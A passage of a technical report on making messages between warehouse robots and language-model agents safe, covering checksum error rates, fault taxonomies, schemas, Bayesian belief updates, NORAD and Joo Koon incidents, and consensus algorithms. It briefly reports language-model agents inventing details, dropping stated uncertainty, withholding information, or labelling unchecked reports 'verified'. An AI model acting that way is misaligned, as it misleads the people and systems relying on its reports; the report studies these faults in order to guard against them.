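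The standard's own formula, as Doebbert and colleagues restate it, adds four residual error rates and multiplies the sum by the number of connections:

$$\lambda_{SCL} = (RR_I + RR_T + RR_A + RR_M) \cdot m$$

The terms are

$$RR_I = RP_I \cdot v \cdot RP_{FSCP,I}$$

$$RR_T = 2^{-LT} \cdot w \cdot R_T \cdot RP_{FSCP,T}$$

$$RR_A = 0$$

$$RR_M = \frac{w \cdot R_M \cdot RP_U}{2^{\,LA + LT + LR + r}}$$

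| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\lambda_{SCL}$ | undetected errors an hour for the whole safety function |
| $RR_I$, $RR_T$, $RR_A$, $RR_M$ | undetected errors an hour from damaged data, bad timing, wrong addresses and masquerade |
| $m$ | the largest number of connections the function may use |
| $v$ | messages an hour |
| $RP_I$ | the probability that a message is damaged and still passes the checksum |
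| $r$ | the length of the checksum in bits |
| $LT$, $LA$ | the lengths in bits of the sequence number or time stamp, and of the identifier |
| $w$ | how many different sequence numbers the receiver would accept at a given moment |
| $R_T$, $R_M$ | out-of-date messages an hour, and masquerading messages an hour |
| $LR$ | the length in bits of any part that the sender transmits twice for comparison |
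| $RP_U$ | the probability that other fields marking a safety message are right by chance |
| $RP_{FSCP,I}$, $RP_{FSCP,T}$ | the probability that any additional checks also miss the error |

The simple calculation covers only $RR_I$, for a single connection. Masquerade hardly matters, since the default $R_M$ is one message per device every 1,000 hours and several checks would have to fail together. Wrong addresses count as zero, provided each message carries an identifier that the checksum protects.

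Timing makes a much larger difference. In the standard's worst case, the designer assumes that every message is out of date, so $R_T = v$. With a 32-bit sequence number, one acceptable value and no additional check, $RR_T$ is then $36{,}000 / 2^{32}$, or $8.4 \times 10^{-6}$ an hour, which is 8,400 times the target. The designer would need 46 bits, or a second check on timing, to get below the target. The assumption is pessimistic, because real networks rarely deliver only old messages and the formula treats their sequence numbers as random.

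The assumption that one message in 10,000 is corrupted may also be too optimistic. The standard assumes that each bit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, unless the designer can prove a lower figure. At that rate, 72 per cent of 128-bit messages contain an error. The designer then has to work out $RP_I$ for the particular polynomial and message length.

A real 32-bit checksum can also miss more than 1 error in $2^{32}$ ($2.3 \times 10^{-10}$). The OPC Foundation's *Probabilistic considerations (informative)* gives an upper limit of $4.0 \times 10^{-10}$ for the polynomial in its design. At that limit, the warehouse example comes to $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$ an hour, which doesn't meet the target. At message lengths that the design doesn't support, the checksum can miss errors several orders of magnitude more often.

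The OPC Foundation avoids the uncertainty about noise by limiting how many errors the receiver tolerates. In its *PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link*, a SIL 3 receiver that detects two errors within 60 minutes switches to fail-safe values until an operator resets it. This keeps detected errors to about one an hour, and undetected ones below $4.0 \times 10^{-10}$ an hour. The limit also makes the link less available. With 3.6 corrupted messages an hour, the planner's link to B would have an error every 17 minutes on average and would soon shut down.

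All these figures also assume that noise flips each bit independently. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) cautions that this model may not fit several types of error, especially if the network encrypts its traffic. With some kinds of encryption, one wrong bit on the radio link can scramble a whole block of the decrypted message. A designer who adds encryption below the safety checks therefore has to revisit the calculation.

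### Faults of meaning

A checksum protects a message only from the moment the sender calculates it. If the map service wrongly believes that aisle 4 is clear, its report can have the right checksum, number, time stamp and identifiers. *prEN 50159* acknowledges the limit: compliance does not "give protection against intentional or unintentional misuse coming from authorized sources". At least five kinds of fault can pass every delivery check:

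- Missing content. The planner orders robot A to aisle 4 but leaves out "after B has left".
- Stale content. At ten o'clock the map service reports what a robot saw at nine. The time stamp is fresh because it records when the service sent the message, not when the robot looked.
- Wrong units. The planner gives a distance in feet, and B reads it in metres.
- Ambiguity. "Clear aisle 4" may be a report that the aisle is empty or a command to empty it.
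- Unstated assumptions. The map service calls an aisle clear if a one-metre robot fits through, but A's load is a metre and a half wide.

The best-known example is NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, lost on arrival at Mars in September 1999. NASA's Mishap Investigation Board reported that year that the contractor's ground software had given the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds. The navigation team's software read the figures as newton-seconds, as the interface specification required, and so underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft passed about 57 kilometres above the planet instead of the planned 226. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files containing these figures because of format errors. The team noticed and corrected those errors, but the wrong unit remained because a number in the wrong unit is still a valid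 number.

### Seven families of fault that a receiver can see

Faults of meaning are common in language-model teams, which pass on so much of their work as ordinary text. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, drew up a list that covers both delivery and meaning. They extracted 57 descriptions of faults and effects from 31 standards, specifications and studies, merged them into 43 candidates, and had two researchers classify each one independently. The result has 29 categories, of which 20 are network faults, two are groups of consequences for the agents or their work, and seven are families of fault as the receiving agent meets them:

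| Family | What the receiver gets | Nearest delivery fault |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | A message that is late or misses its deadline | Delay |
| Availability | No message, although it needed one | Loss |
| Semantic integrity | A usable message whose meaning has changed, or that belongs to something else | Corruption, wrong address |
| Parseability and completeness | A message it cannot read, or one without required content or evidence | Corruption |
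| Multiplicity and idempotency | The same request or delivery more than once | Repetition |
| Ordering and freshness | Messages out of order, or an old state of affairs | Wrong order, delay |
| Contract validity | Structured data with the wrong fields, types or relations | None |

The researchers kept network faults separate because they don't correspond one to one with the faults an agent sees. For example, agents received duplicate requests when a sender retried, but not when the network duplicated packets. The program that runs the agents can also cause faults that a designer would miss by testing only the network, such as attaching a correctly delivered reply to the wrong task.

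Incomplete messages deserve particular attention. When Zhou and colleagues injected faults on purpose, 76.2 per cent of the fully recorded failures that followed an incomplete message gave no immediate sign of trouble.

However, the list covers only faults that arise between one agent's output and the next agent's input. It leaves out errors that come purely from a model's own reasoning, such as a planner writing "feet" when it means "metres". A wrong number is equally dangerous to the worker behind robot B wherever it came from, so a designer needs to go through the five faults of meaning as well as the seven families on this list.

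### How often language-model teams show these faults

The largest collection of evidence is MAST, a classification of failures by Cemri, Pan and colleagues in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It covers more than 1,600 traces, the records of what the agents did and wrote, from seven systems. The researchers distinguished 14 failure modes in three groups. Problems between agents made up about 32 per cent of the failures, and the rest came from the design of the system or from poor checking of results. The group has six modes:

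| Mode | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action does not match its reasoning | 13.2% |
| The conversation drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent does not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| The conversation restarts without reason | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores another's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds information | 0.85% |

The 32 per cent overstates the role of messages because it includes cases where an agent reasons correctly and then does something else, which can happen even when every message it sent and received was correct. Without those cases and the ones where agents drift from the task, about 12 per cent remains. On the other hand, the researchers counted the loss of earlier conversation, at 2.8 per cent, as a design problem, although this report would count it as a lost message. A language model also did most of the labelling, after the researchers compared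 its judgements with those of human experts.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at individual messages between agents, in 824 logs, and found far more missing information. They sorted the errors into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | A wrong fact, malformed structure or wrong unit passes on as if it were correct | 36.8% |
| Data gap | The sender leaves out a condition, unit or special case | 29.1% |
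| Referential drift | Two agents use one name for different things, or different names for one thing | 27.3% |
| Capability gap | The task goes to an agent that isn't suited to it | 6.8% |

"Signal corruption" here can mean that the sender wrote the wrong fact, so it has little to do with noise. A data gap includes any detail missing from a handoff, which makes it much broader than MAST's withheld information, where an agent has something useful and fails to share it. This probably explains much of the difference between 0.85 and 29.1 per cent. Both studies give shares of errors, not the chance that a given message is faulty, so a designer can't use their figures in a calculation like the one for checksums. They also date from 2025, and newer models may make different mistakes.

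Lin and colleagues then built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each handoff and decides whether to ask a question first, whom to ask and what to ask. It learned from a stronger model's examples and then by trial and error, with a reward when its question left nothing more to clarify and penalties for having to ask again and for asking often. Across five benchmarks, it raised accuracy by up to 4.69 per cent and added less than 10 per cent to time and cost.

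The gain is modest, given that the researchers attribute most failures to these handoffs. A question helps only if the agent being asked has the right answer. If the planner left out "after B has left", it can supply the condition when asked. If the map service wrongly lists the aisle as clear, it will repeat the error, and the receiver needs evidence from another source.

### Fixed formats and free text

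A designer can prevent some of these faults by giving messages a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a message must have and the values each may take. A language-model planner could tell robot B in free text that "aisle 7 should be fine now". With a schema, it has to fill in fields instead:

| Field | Rule | What the rule catches | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | "report" or "command" | A message that could be either | The sender picks the wrong one |
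| Aisle | A whole number from 1 to 12 | A missing or impossible aisle | It is the wrong aisle |
| Status | "clear", "blocked" or "unknown" | Vague wording such as "should be fine" | "Clear" is false, or the two agents define it differently |
| Time of observation | Required, with time zone | A report of unknown age | The sender puts in the time of sending |
| Free width | A number, always in metres | A missing width | The number is in feet but looks plausible |

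An ordinary program can apply all these rules without any knowledge of warehouses. It should do this instead of the receiving language model, which may overlook missing information. In one of Zhou and colleagues' runs, a verifying agent accepted a message that lacked three required fields, although the rules called for rejecting such messages.

A schema cannot check whether a message's content is true. A field for the unit also gives only limited protection. The Mars Climate Orbiter's interface specification already prescribed the right unit, but the numbers were not checked against it. A range limit catches gross errors, such as an aisle 40 metres wide, but may miss an error of a factor of three because the resulting width can still be believable.

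Fixed formats have drawbacks too. Somebody has to agree the fields in advance and update every agent when they change. There may be no field for something nobody foresaw, such as oil on the floor. If a field is compulsory and the agent doesn't know the answer, a language model may invent one, which is why the status above includes "unknown". Strict formats may also impair the model's reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found this effect when models had to answer in formats such as JSON, a common notation for labelled data, though they sometimes did better at classification. Those models are now several generations old, so a designer should measure the effect on the model in use. Letting the model reason in free text before filling in the fields may avoid much of the problem.

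A reasonable compromise is to put everything that can start or permit a movement into fixed fields and add one free-text field. The receiver can use the free text as a reason to be more careful, for example by slowing down when it mentions oil, but never as permission to move.

### What the agent protocols check

Zhou and colleagues mention two protocols for this kind of traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Both have changed quickly, and the details below apply to their 2025 versions, so a designer should check them against the version in use.

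MCP gives each request an identifier that the reply must repeat, so the agent can match replies to requests. Every tool must publish a schema for its inputs, and the server that runs the tool must check the inputs. A schema for the results is optional. If there is one, the server's results must follow it, but the specification only recommends that the receiving side check them. A tool can also return plain text, so a map tool in the warehouse could send "aisle 4 clear" and still comply.

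A2A gives messages and tasks identifiers, and labels each part of a message as text, a file or structured data. It does not prescribe a schema for the structured data, so the sender can include any fields. Agents describe their skills to each other largely in ordinary language, which makes a capability gap possible. A task can enter an "input required" state, in which the agent can stop and ask for missing information, but the agent has to notice that something is missing.

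MCP and A2A mostly rely on the underlying network connection to prevent damage and keep messages in order, but the connection does not protect a message once it is waiting in an agent's own queue. Neither protocol requires the sender to state when someone observed a fact or what units a number is in. They also have no equivalent of FIPA's distinction between *inform* and *request*. The role on an A2A message shows which side sent it, but not whether it is a report or a command. A designer can add required fields for observation time, units and message type to MCP's result schemas and A2A's structured data, and have a program at the receiving end reject any message without them.

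## Keep bad messages from becoming false beliefs

A report can arrive on time, in the right format and with every required field, and still be wrong. The receiver should therefore use it as evidence to update its beliefs instead of copying it into the world model. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update, but its assumptions often fail when agents pass reports to each other. Most of the guards in this section deal with those failures.

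### How one report changes a belief

Suppose that aisle 4 is occupied 10 per cent of the time. Before any report arrives, the planner's belief in "occupied" is 0.10. The map service reports either "clear" or "blocked". It reports "clear" for 98 per cent of empty aisles, but also for 2 per cent of occupied ones, which are its misses. After one "clear", the belief in "occupied" is

$$P(\text{occupied} \mid \text{"clear"}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.10}{0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.98 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.002}{0.884} \approx 0.0023$$

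Odds make it easier to track the effect of several reports. The odds of "occupied" start at 1 to 9, and each "clear" report multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, $0.02/0.98 = 1/49$. One report brings them to 1 to 441, which is the same probability as before, 0.0023.

Whether that is low enough depends on how bad a collision is compared with a needless detour. If a collision is as bad as 200 detours, the planner should send a robot in only when the belief is below 1/200, or 0.005. One "clear" report is then enough if the planner is right about the service and about where the report came from. The table shows what happens when it is wrong.

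| What happened | Planner's belief in "occupied" | Belief the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| One "clear" from a service that misses 2% | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| One "clear" from a service that really misses 20% | 0.0023 | 0.022 |
| One "clear" that arrives by three paths and counts as three | 0.0000009 | 0.0023 |
| The same, followed by one true "blocked" | 0.00005 | 0.10 |

In the second row, perhaps dirt on a camera has raised the miss rate. The planner still sends robots in, but about 22 of every 1,000 aisles reported clear are now blocked, instead of two. The planner can't detect this from the messages, so somebody has to measure the miss rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the service misses no more than 2 per cent of blocked aisles, a tester needs to see it detect 149 in a row, because $0.98^{149} \approx 0.05$. If one aisle in ten is blocked, finding that many takes nearly 1,500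 random visits.

The third row breaks a condition of the rule itself. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the general form for $m$ reports $z_1, \dots, z_m$ about a state $x$:

$$p(x \mid z_1, \dots, z_m) \propto p(x) \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(z_i \mid x)$$

The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent given the true state. When an aisle is occupied, a mistake in one report must not make a mistake in another more likely. Copies of a single report violate this because if one is wrong, they all are. If the planner counts three copies as three reports, its estimated probability that the aisle is occupied falls to about one in a million, even though the second and third copies add no information.

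The last row shows the worst consequence. A true "blocked" message should bring the belief back to 0.10 and keep the robot out, but the overconfident planner's belief barely changes. It would take four such warnings for the planner to rate "occupied" as more likely than not.

### NORAD, June 1980

In 1980, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, constantly sent messages to three other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that a chip failed in the multiplexer, the device that turned the computers' results into messages, and replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. The errors differed between command posts.

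At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Within minutes, staff at all the command posts concluded that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were seeing different numbers. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off anyway, under the procedure for such alerts.

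NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the false warnings returned, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to the president, reports that the same component had caused a six-second false warning on 28 May. It also reports that engineers had changed the software after 3 June to recognise the error, but the changed software did not immediately identify it on 6 June.

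GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, attributed the failures of 1979 and 1980 to procedural errors and insufficient software checks on outgoing warnings. NORAD and SAC made several changes:

- The line-check message got its own format, without any missile counts. A message in the real warning format now set off an alert at NORAD.
- New software traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input, and engineers added a cyclic redundancy check.
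- A new display showed NORAD's staff what the other posts were receiving. Until then they had no way of knowing.
- SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the data direct from the sensors before alerting the crews, under most conditions.

The new format was probably the most valuable change, because a few wrong digits could no longer turn a routine message into a warning. A checksum calculated after the multiplexer had processed the message would have missed the error, because it would have matched the false count. Checking messages against the sensors protects the receiver from more kinds of error, but SAC could do this only because it had a separate line to some of the sensors.

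GAO wrote that the false warnings nearly caused an international crisis, while Senators Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. The sequence of events supports the senators' narrower claim about nuclear war, because starting the engines was easy to reverse and a nuclear mission needed many further decisions.

### Joo Koon, November 2017

On 15 November 2017, a train in Singapore ran into the back of another that was standing at Joo Koon station. Khaw (2018), in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, put the number of injured at 37. The line was changing from an old signalling system to a new one supplied by Thales, which keeps a moving protective zone around each train. Land Transport Guru's *CBTC Implementation Part 2 Train Collision*, an enthusiast site's account that draws on the transport authority's findings,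 makes it possible to follow how the first train lost its zone:

1. The train's on-board equipment could not communicate with the new system. By design, the system then treated the train as an obstruction and put a substitute zone around it.
2. The train crossed a set of points whose circuit engineers had not yet modified for the new system. There the new system was only running in the background, and it registered the points as "moving" indefinitely. Its software did not allow for this, so it failed to carry the zone across.
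3. Thales had connected the background system to the live one the day before. If they had still been separate, the live system would have put a new zone around the train when it reached that part of the line.
4. At Pioneer, the station before Joo Koon, the driver noticed the fault and reported it. The control centre sent the train on to Joo Koon to let its passengers off. While the platform doors were open, another safeguard marked the track as occupied, and the train behind stopped about 36 metres short of the platform.
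5. The driver closed the platform doors, which lifted that safeguard. The second train moved off automatically and hit the first about ten seconds later, at around 16 kilometres an hour.

The circuit at the points was therefore incompatible with the new system. The signalling software had no entry for the first train and wrongly treated the missing entry as a clear track. Closing the doors then served as permission, as the "No" did in Austin. Points normally finish moving within seconds, so a time limit on the "moving" status would have exposed the problem well before the train reached Joo Koon.

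The people involved also had a false belief. *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018) acknowledged that neither the drivers nor the control centre knew that a train could lose its protection. Their training had taught them that at least one zone would always be active. If they had known, the second driver could have switched to manual driving or pressed the emergency stop.

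Thales modified the circuit the next day and set out to change the software so that the zone would cross any points regardless of their reported status. The authorities split the line so that trains no longer switched between systems mid-journey, and Thales agreed to build a simulation facility for further tests. The later *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* reported that the whole line had moved to the new system. A warehouse designer can apply the software change directly by treating any space that might hold something the map has lost track of as occupied until somebody has checked it.

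### Let old reports fade

A belief should weaken as the observation behind it gets older. For an aisle that becomes blocked and clears again at constant average rates, the belief in "occupied" after time $t$ is

$$p(t) = \pi + (p_0 - \pi)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here $p_0$ is the belief just after the report, $\pi$ is the share of time the aisle is occupied, and $\tau$ sets how fast the report loses its value. If the aisle is occupied 10 per cent of the time and an obstruction lasts half an hour on average, $\tau$ is 27 minutes.

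| Age of the "clear" report | Belief in "occupied" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0023 |
| 46 seconds | 0.005 |
| 5 minutes | 0.019 |
| 1 hour | 0.089 |

With a threshold of 0.005, the planner can rely on the report for 46 seconds. After an hour, the report is almost useless. An age limit calculated this way is much easier to justify than a round number, but it is only as accurate as the estimate of how often pallets fall.

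The uncertainty in a reported position grows as the report ages. A Kalman filter, the standard method for combining measurements of something that moves, adds variance at every step to allow for unpredictable motion. In the simplest case, the variance after time $t$ is $\sigma_0^2 + qt$, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the original measurement and $q$ describes how much the object tends to wander. For people, a worst-case limit is safer. A worker who can walk at 1.5 metres a second may be anywhere within six metres of a position reported four seconds ago.

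Both methods need the time an observation was made, not the time it arrived. In an example by Gammelli and colleagues, a radar measurement taken at 1.000 seconds arrives at 1.030. If the receiver applies it as though it were new, the estimate shifts and its stated uncertainty is wrong. The receiver should keep a short history so that it can insert a late report at the time of the observation and recalculate everything since. For satellite positions that sometimes arrive 300 milliseconds late, Gammelli and colleagues use a history of one second. The receiver can discard a report older than the history, or use it with a larger uncertainty.

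The history also protects against reports that arrive out of order. Suppose robot A sees a worker in aisle 7 at 10:00:00 and robot B sees the aisle empty at 10:00:05, but A's report arrives last. A planner that keeps only the last report to arrive will believe the worker is still there. If A had seen the aisle empty and B had then seen a worker, the planner would believe an occupied aisle was empty.

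### Count each observation once

Every report needs provenance, a record of where its content came from, so that the planner doesn't count copies as new evidence. The map service could label an observation "camera 2, 09:00:14", and every agent that passes it on would keep the label. The planner would count each label only once, so three messages with the same label would leave the belief at 0.0023.

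Labels work less well when agents pass on conclusions. Robot A might combine camera 2's image with its own laser scan and send only the result. The planner then needs the labels of every input to that result, and the list grows each time an agent combines conclusions again. Estimates can also travel in loops. If B sends an estimate to A, and A merges it with its own and sends the result back, B may mistake its own estimate for independent confirmation. Gammelli and colleagues suggest that, where possible, agents exchange innovations, which are the differences between what their sensors measured and what they expected. Innovations from separate agents are closer to independent than their finished estimates are.

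Often the receiver cannot find out how much two estimates have in common. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in groups of agents. Covariance intersection is a way of combining estimates that is safe whatever they share. For two estimates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ with covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, which describe their uncertainty in each direction, the result is

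$$\Sigma_{CI}^{-1} = \omega\,\Sigma_1^{-1} + (1-\omega)\,\Sigma_2^{-1}$$

$$\mu_{CI} = \Sigma_{CI}\left(\omega\,\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1 + (1-\omega)\,\Sigma_2^{-1}\mu_2\right)$$

The weight $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1, and the receiver chooses it to make the resulting uncertainty as small as possible.

Suppose two agents relay the same estimate of a pallet's position, with a variance of 4 square metres. Naive fusion treats the copies as independent and adds their precisions, the inverses of their variances:

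$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 2$$

Covariance intersection gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\omega}{4} + \frac{1-\omega}{4} = \frac{1}{4}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 4$$

The variance of 4 is correct because the copy added no information. With ten copies, naive fusion would give a variance of 0.4, while covariance intersection would still give 4.

For a single number, this method never does better than keeping the more precise estimate. It becomes useful when the agents know different things. Suppose robot A can measure the pallet's position well along the aisle but poorly across it, and B the reverse:

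| Estimate | Variance along the aisle | Variance across the aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 | 16 |
| Robot B | 16 | 1 |
| Naive fusion | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Covariance intersection, $\omega = 1/2$ | 1.88 | 1.88 |

The combined estimate is far better overall than either robot's alone, even though its stated precision is only half that of naive fusion. If the robots' errors were independent, the method would waste information. *State Estimation* (2026) makes this criticism, calling the method's estimates pessimistic because it treats all the data as totally correlated. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method gives a tighter safe bound for two estimates if nothing is known about their correlation. A better method may exist for three or more estimates.

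*Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) applies covariance intersection to drones that track objects at sea. Each drone runs its own filter for every object but shares only the estimated position and its uncertainty. The drones may have seen the same things, started from the same assumptions or relayed each other's tracks, so treating their estimates as independent would make the combined estimate overconfident.

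The guarantee holds only if no incoming estimate understates its uncertainty. If the map service reports a variance of 4 when its errors actually have a variance of 25, covariance intersection still uses 4. A sensible policy is to use ordinary fusion where the labels show that observations are separate, and covariance intersection where the labels are missing.

### Reports that don't fit

The receiver can also compare a new report with what it expected. Gammelli and colleagues do this with the normalised innovation squared (NIS). For a report of a single number, the NIS is the squared difference between the report and the prediction, divided by the expected variance of that difference. If the model is correct, the NIS stays below 3.84 in 95 per cent of cases, so the receiver can reject any report with a higher value.

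Suppose the planner believes that robot A is 10 metres along the aisle, with a variance of 4, and A reports 15 metres, also with a variance of 4. The NIS is $5^2/(4+4) = 3.1$, and the planner accepts the report. Now suppose the planner had counted one observation ten times, and so calculates a variance of 0.4 for its belief. The NIS becomes $5^2/(0.4+4) = 5.7$, and the planner rejects the same report. Double counting can therefore make the test reject reports that would correct the planner's belief.

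Even a well-tuned test at this level rejects one true report in 20. The receiver should record each rejection, because a pattern can reveal the cause. If one sensor's NIS keeps rising, the receiver can assume a larger variance for that sensor, which gives its reports less weight. If the values stay wrong, Gammelli and colleagues advise looking for an overlooked correlation, a timing error or a bad model of the noise.

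Agents can also compare reports with each other. Suppose several robots have to agree on a pallet's position by repeatedly averaging their estimates with their neighbours'. One faulty robot that keeps reporting 40 metres can pull all the others towards 40. The W-MSR algorithm (weighted mean subsequence reduced) prevents this. With a parameter $F$, the number of bad neighbours to allow for, each robot takes the following steps:

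1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the $F$ largest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
3. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
4. It replaces its own value with a weighted average of that value and the ones it kept.

Suppose $F$ is 1 and a robot with an estimate of 12.0 receives 11.8, 12.1, 12.3 and 40. It discards 11.8 and 40, without needing to know which neighbour is faulty. It then averages the other two values with its own estimate, weighting all three equally, and gets 12.13. Averaging all five values would have given 17.64.

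Success depends on how the robots are connected. *Robustness* here has an exact meaning. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents in it, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) sets out two conditions:

| What may go wrong | Condition on the network | Status |
|---|---|---|
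| Each sound agent has at most $F$ bad neighbours | $(2F+1)$-robust | Sufficient |
| At most $F$ bad agents in the whole network | $(F+1, F+1)$-robust | Necessary and sufficient |

The second condition also counts how many members of the two groups have enough outside neighbours. To allow for one bad neighbour under the first condition, the network has to be 3-robust, which takes at least five robots. With exactly five, at most one pair can lack a direct link.

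Many links don't guarantee agreement. For example, a network might have two groups of four robots, with every robot linked to its whole group and to one robot in the other group. If one group starts at 10 metres and the other at 20, and $F = 1$, each robot sees a single value that differs from its own and discards it. The groups never agree, even though no robot is faulty. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) requires robustness to prevent this kind of stalemate. Checking every pair of groups becomes slow in a large network, so *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) offers a condition that is quicker to compute, based on the smallest number of neighbours that any non-faulty robot has.

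According to *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024), sound agents using W-MSR settle on a value within the range of their initial estimates, so if they all started with the same wrong map, they will agree on the wrong answer. If only robot A can see the pallet, its neighbours will discard A's report as an extreme value. W-MSR is suitable for quantities that every agent can measure, such as a shared clock, but a designer should never use it for warnings.

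### When a faulty agent tells each receiver something different

The failed chip at NORAD sent different numbers to different command posts. Computer scientists call an agent that can send anything to anyone *Byzantine*, whether the cause is malice or a broken part. If messages carry no signatures, $n$ agents can be sure of reaching agreement despite $f$ such agents only if

$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

Three agents are too few to cope with a faulty one. Suppose the planner's memory is damaged, and it reports aisle 4 as "clear" to robot A and "blocked" to robot B. When the robots compare reports, A hears from B that the planner reported "blocked", but A can't tell whether the planner is faulty or B is misquoting it. A should believe the planner if it is sound, so A settles on "clear". B reasons the same way and settles on "blocked". Extra rounds of messages don't help, because the faulty agent can send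 false messages in those too.

With a fourth agent, robot C, the three robots can exchange what they received and take the majority. If the planner sent them "clear", "blocked" and "clear", all three settle on "clear". If the planner works correctly but B misreports its message, A and C still get the correct message from the majority. Tolerating two faulty agents would require seven agents in total, and tolerating three would require ten.

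The agents also need enough separate paths between them. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) states that the number of Byzantine agents must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. Signatures relax the $3f+1$ limit because B can no longer misquote a message that the planner signed.

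Most warehouses don't need this much protection for an aisle report, because a robot that receives conflicting reports can stop, or go and look. The bound matters when agents have to reach the same decision and can't safely wait, such as when two vehicles are about to share a crossing. It guarantees only that the agents agree. In the example with four agents, "clear" won the vote because the faulty planner happened to send it twice, and it would have won even if the aisle had been blocked.

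### Reports between language-model agents

A robot's position report usually comes with a variance, but a sentence from a language model usually has no such measure of uncertainty. The model that reads the sentence may also rewrite it before passing it on. This creates three problems.

A message can lose its uncertainty when another agent summarises it. Suppose an agent examines a camera image and writes "aisle 4 appears clear, but the far end is in shadow", and a second agent summarises this as "aisle 4 is clear". If the first agent misses 30 per cent of obstructions when the far end is dark, the planner's belief that the aisle is occupied should be 0.033. Instead, the planner treats the summary as an ordinary "clear" report and uses 0.0023, which is about 14 times too low.

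Agents also guess at missing details. A handoff might mention a fallen pallet without giving its position, and the next agent, asked for a complete route plan, might write that it's at the north end. Later readers can't tell that nobody saw it there. Lin and colleagues found missing details in many handoffs, so agents have many chances to make such guesses. A clarifying question, like those AgentAsk generates, can sometimes prevent them.

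Finally, agents may mistake agreement for independent evidence. For example, the planner asks three agents whether aisle 4 is clear, and all three say yes because they have read the same note in shared memory. As when one "clear" message arrives by three paths, the planner has only one source. The repetition is harder to notice here because each agent phrases its answer differently and may add its own plausible reasons.

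The best protection is to pass the evidence along with the claim:

| Part of the report | Weak handoff | Better handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Aisle 4 is clear | No obstruction visible in aisle 4 |
| Evidence | None | Camera 2, image 5518 |
| Time of observation | None | 09:00:14 |
| Known limits | None | Far end in shadow |
| Status | None | Not verified by a second source |

An ordinary program should copy the evidence, time and limits from one message to the next, so that no language model can reword them. The program can also check that the image exists and that its time matches. It can't judge whether the image shows an empty aisle, so a person, another sensor or a model that looks at the image itself should check that.

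Before a claim can trigger physical movement, the receiver should check it against the source, for example by opening image 5518 instead of asking the agent that summarised it. This catches lost qualifications and invented details before they spread to other agents. It doesn't catch mistakes in the source. If a pallet is outside the camera's view, rechecking the image won't reveal it.

Independent evidence is much more informative than repetition. If the map service actually misses 20 per cent of occupied aisles, the probability that an aisle is occupied after the service reports "clear" is 0.022. Two more copies of that report leave the probability unchanged. If robot B instead checks the aisle with a laser scanner that reports "clear" for 5 per cent of occupied aisles and 95 per cent of empty ones, a "clear" from the scanner lowers the probability to about 0.0012, even though the scanner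 is less accurate than the map service is advertised to be.

Rechecking everything would be slow and expensive, so a reasonable rule is to mark unchecked reports "not verified" and limit what they can do. For example, an unverified report may slow or stop a robot but can't send it into an aisle. The program must set the label based on whether a check took place, since a language model may write "verified" simply because the word fits the sentence. Fault-injection tests can measure how much these checks help in a particular system.

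### Shared origins and true warnings

Two sources can look separate and still share a cause of error, such as the same camera, map, power supply or language model. A small amount of sharing already does a lot of damage. Suppose the planner receives two "clear" reports, each from a source that misses 2 per cent, and that with probability $c$ the second merely repeats the first:

| Chance $c$ that the second report repeats the first | Belief in "occupied" after two "clear" reports |
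|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0023 |

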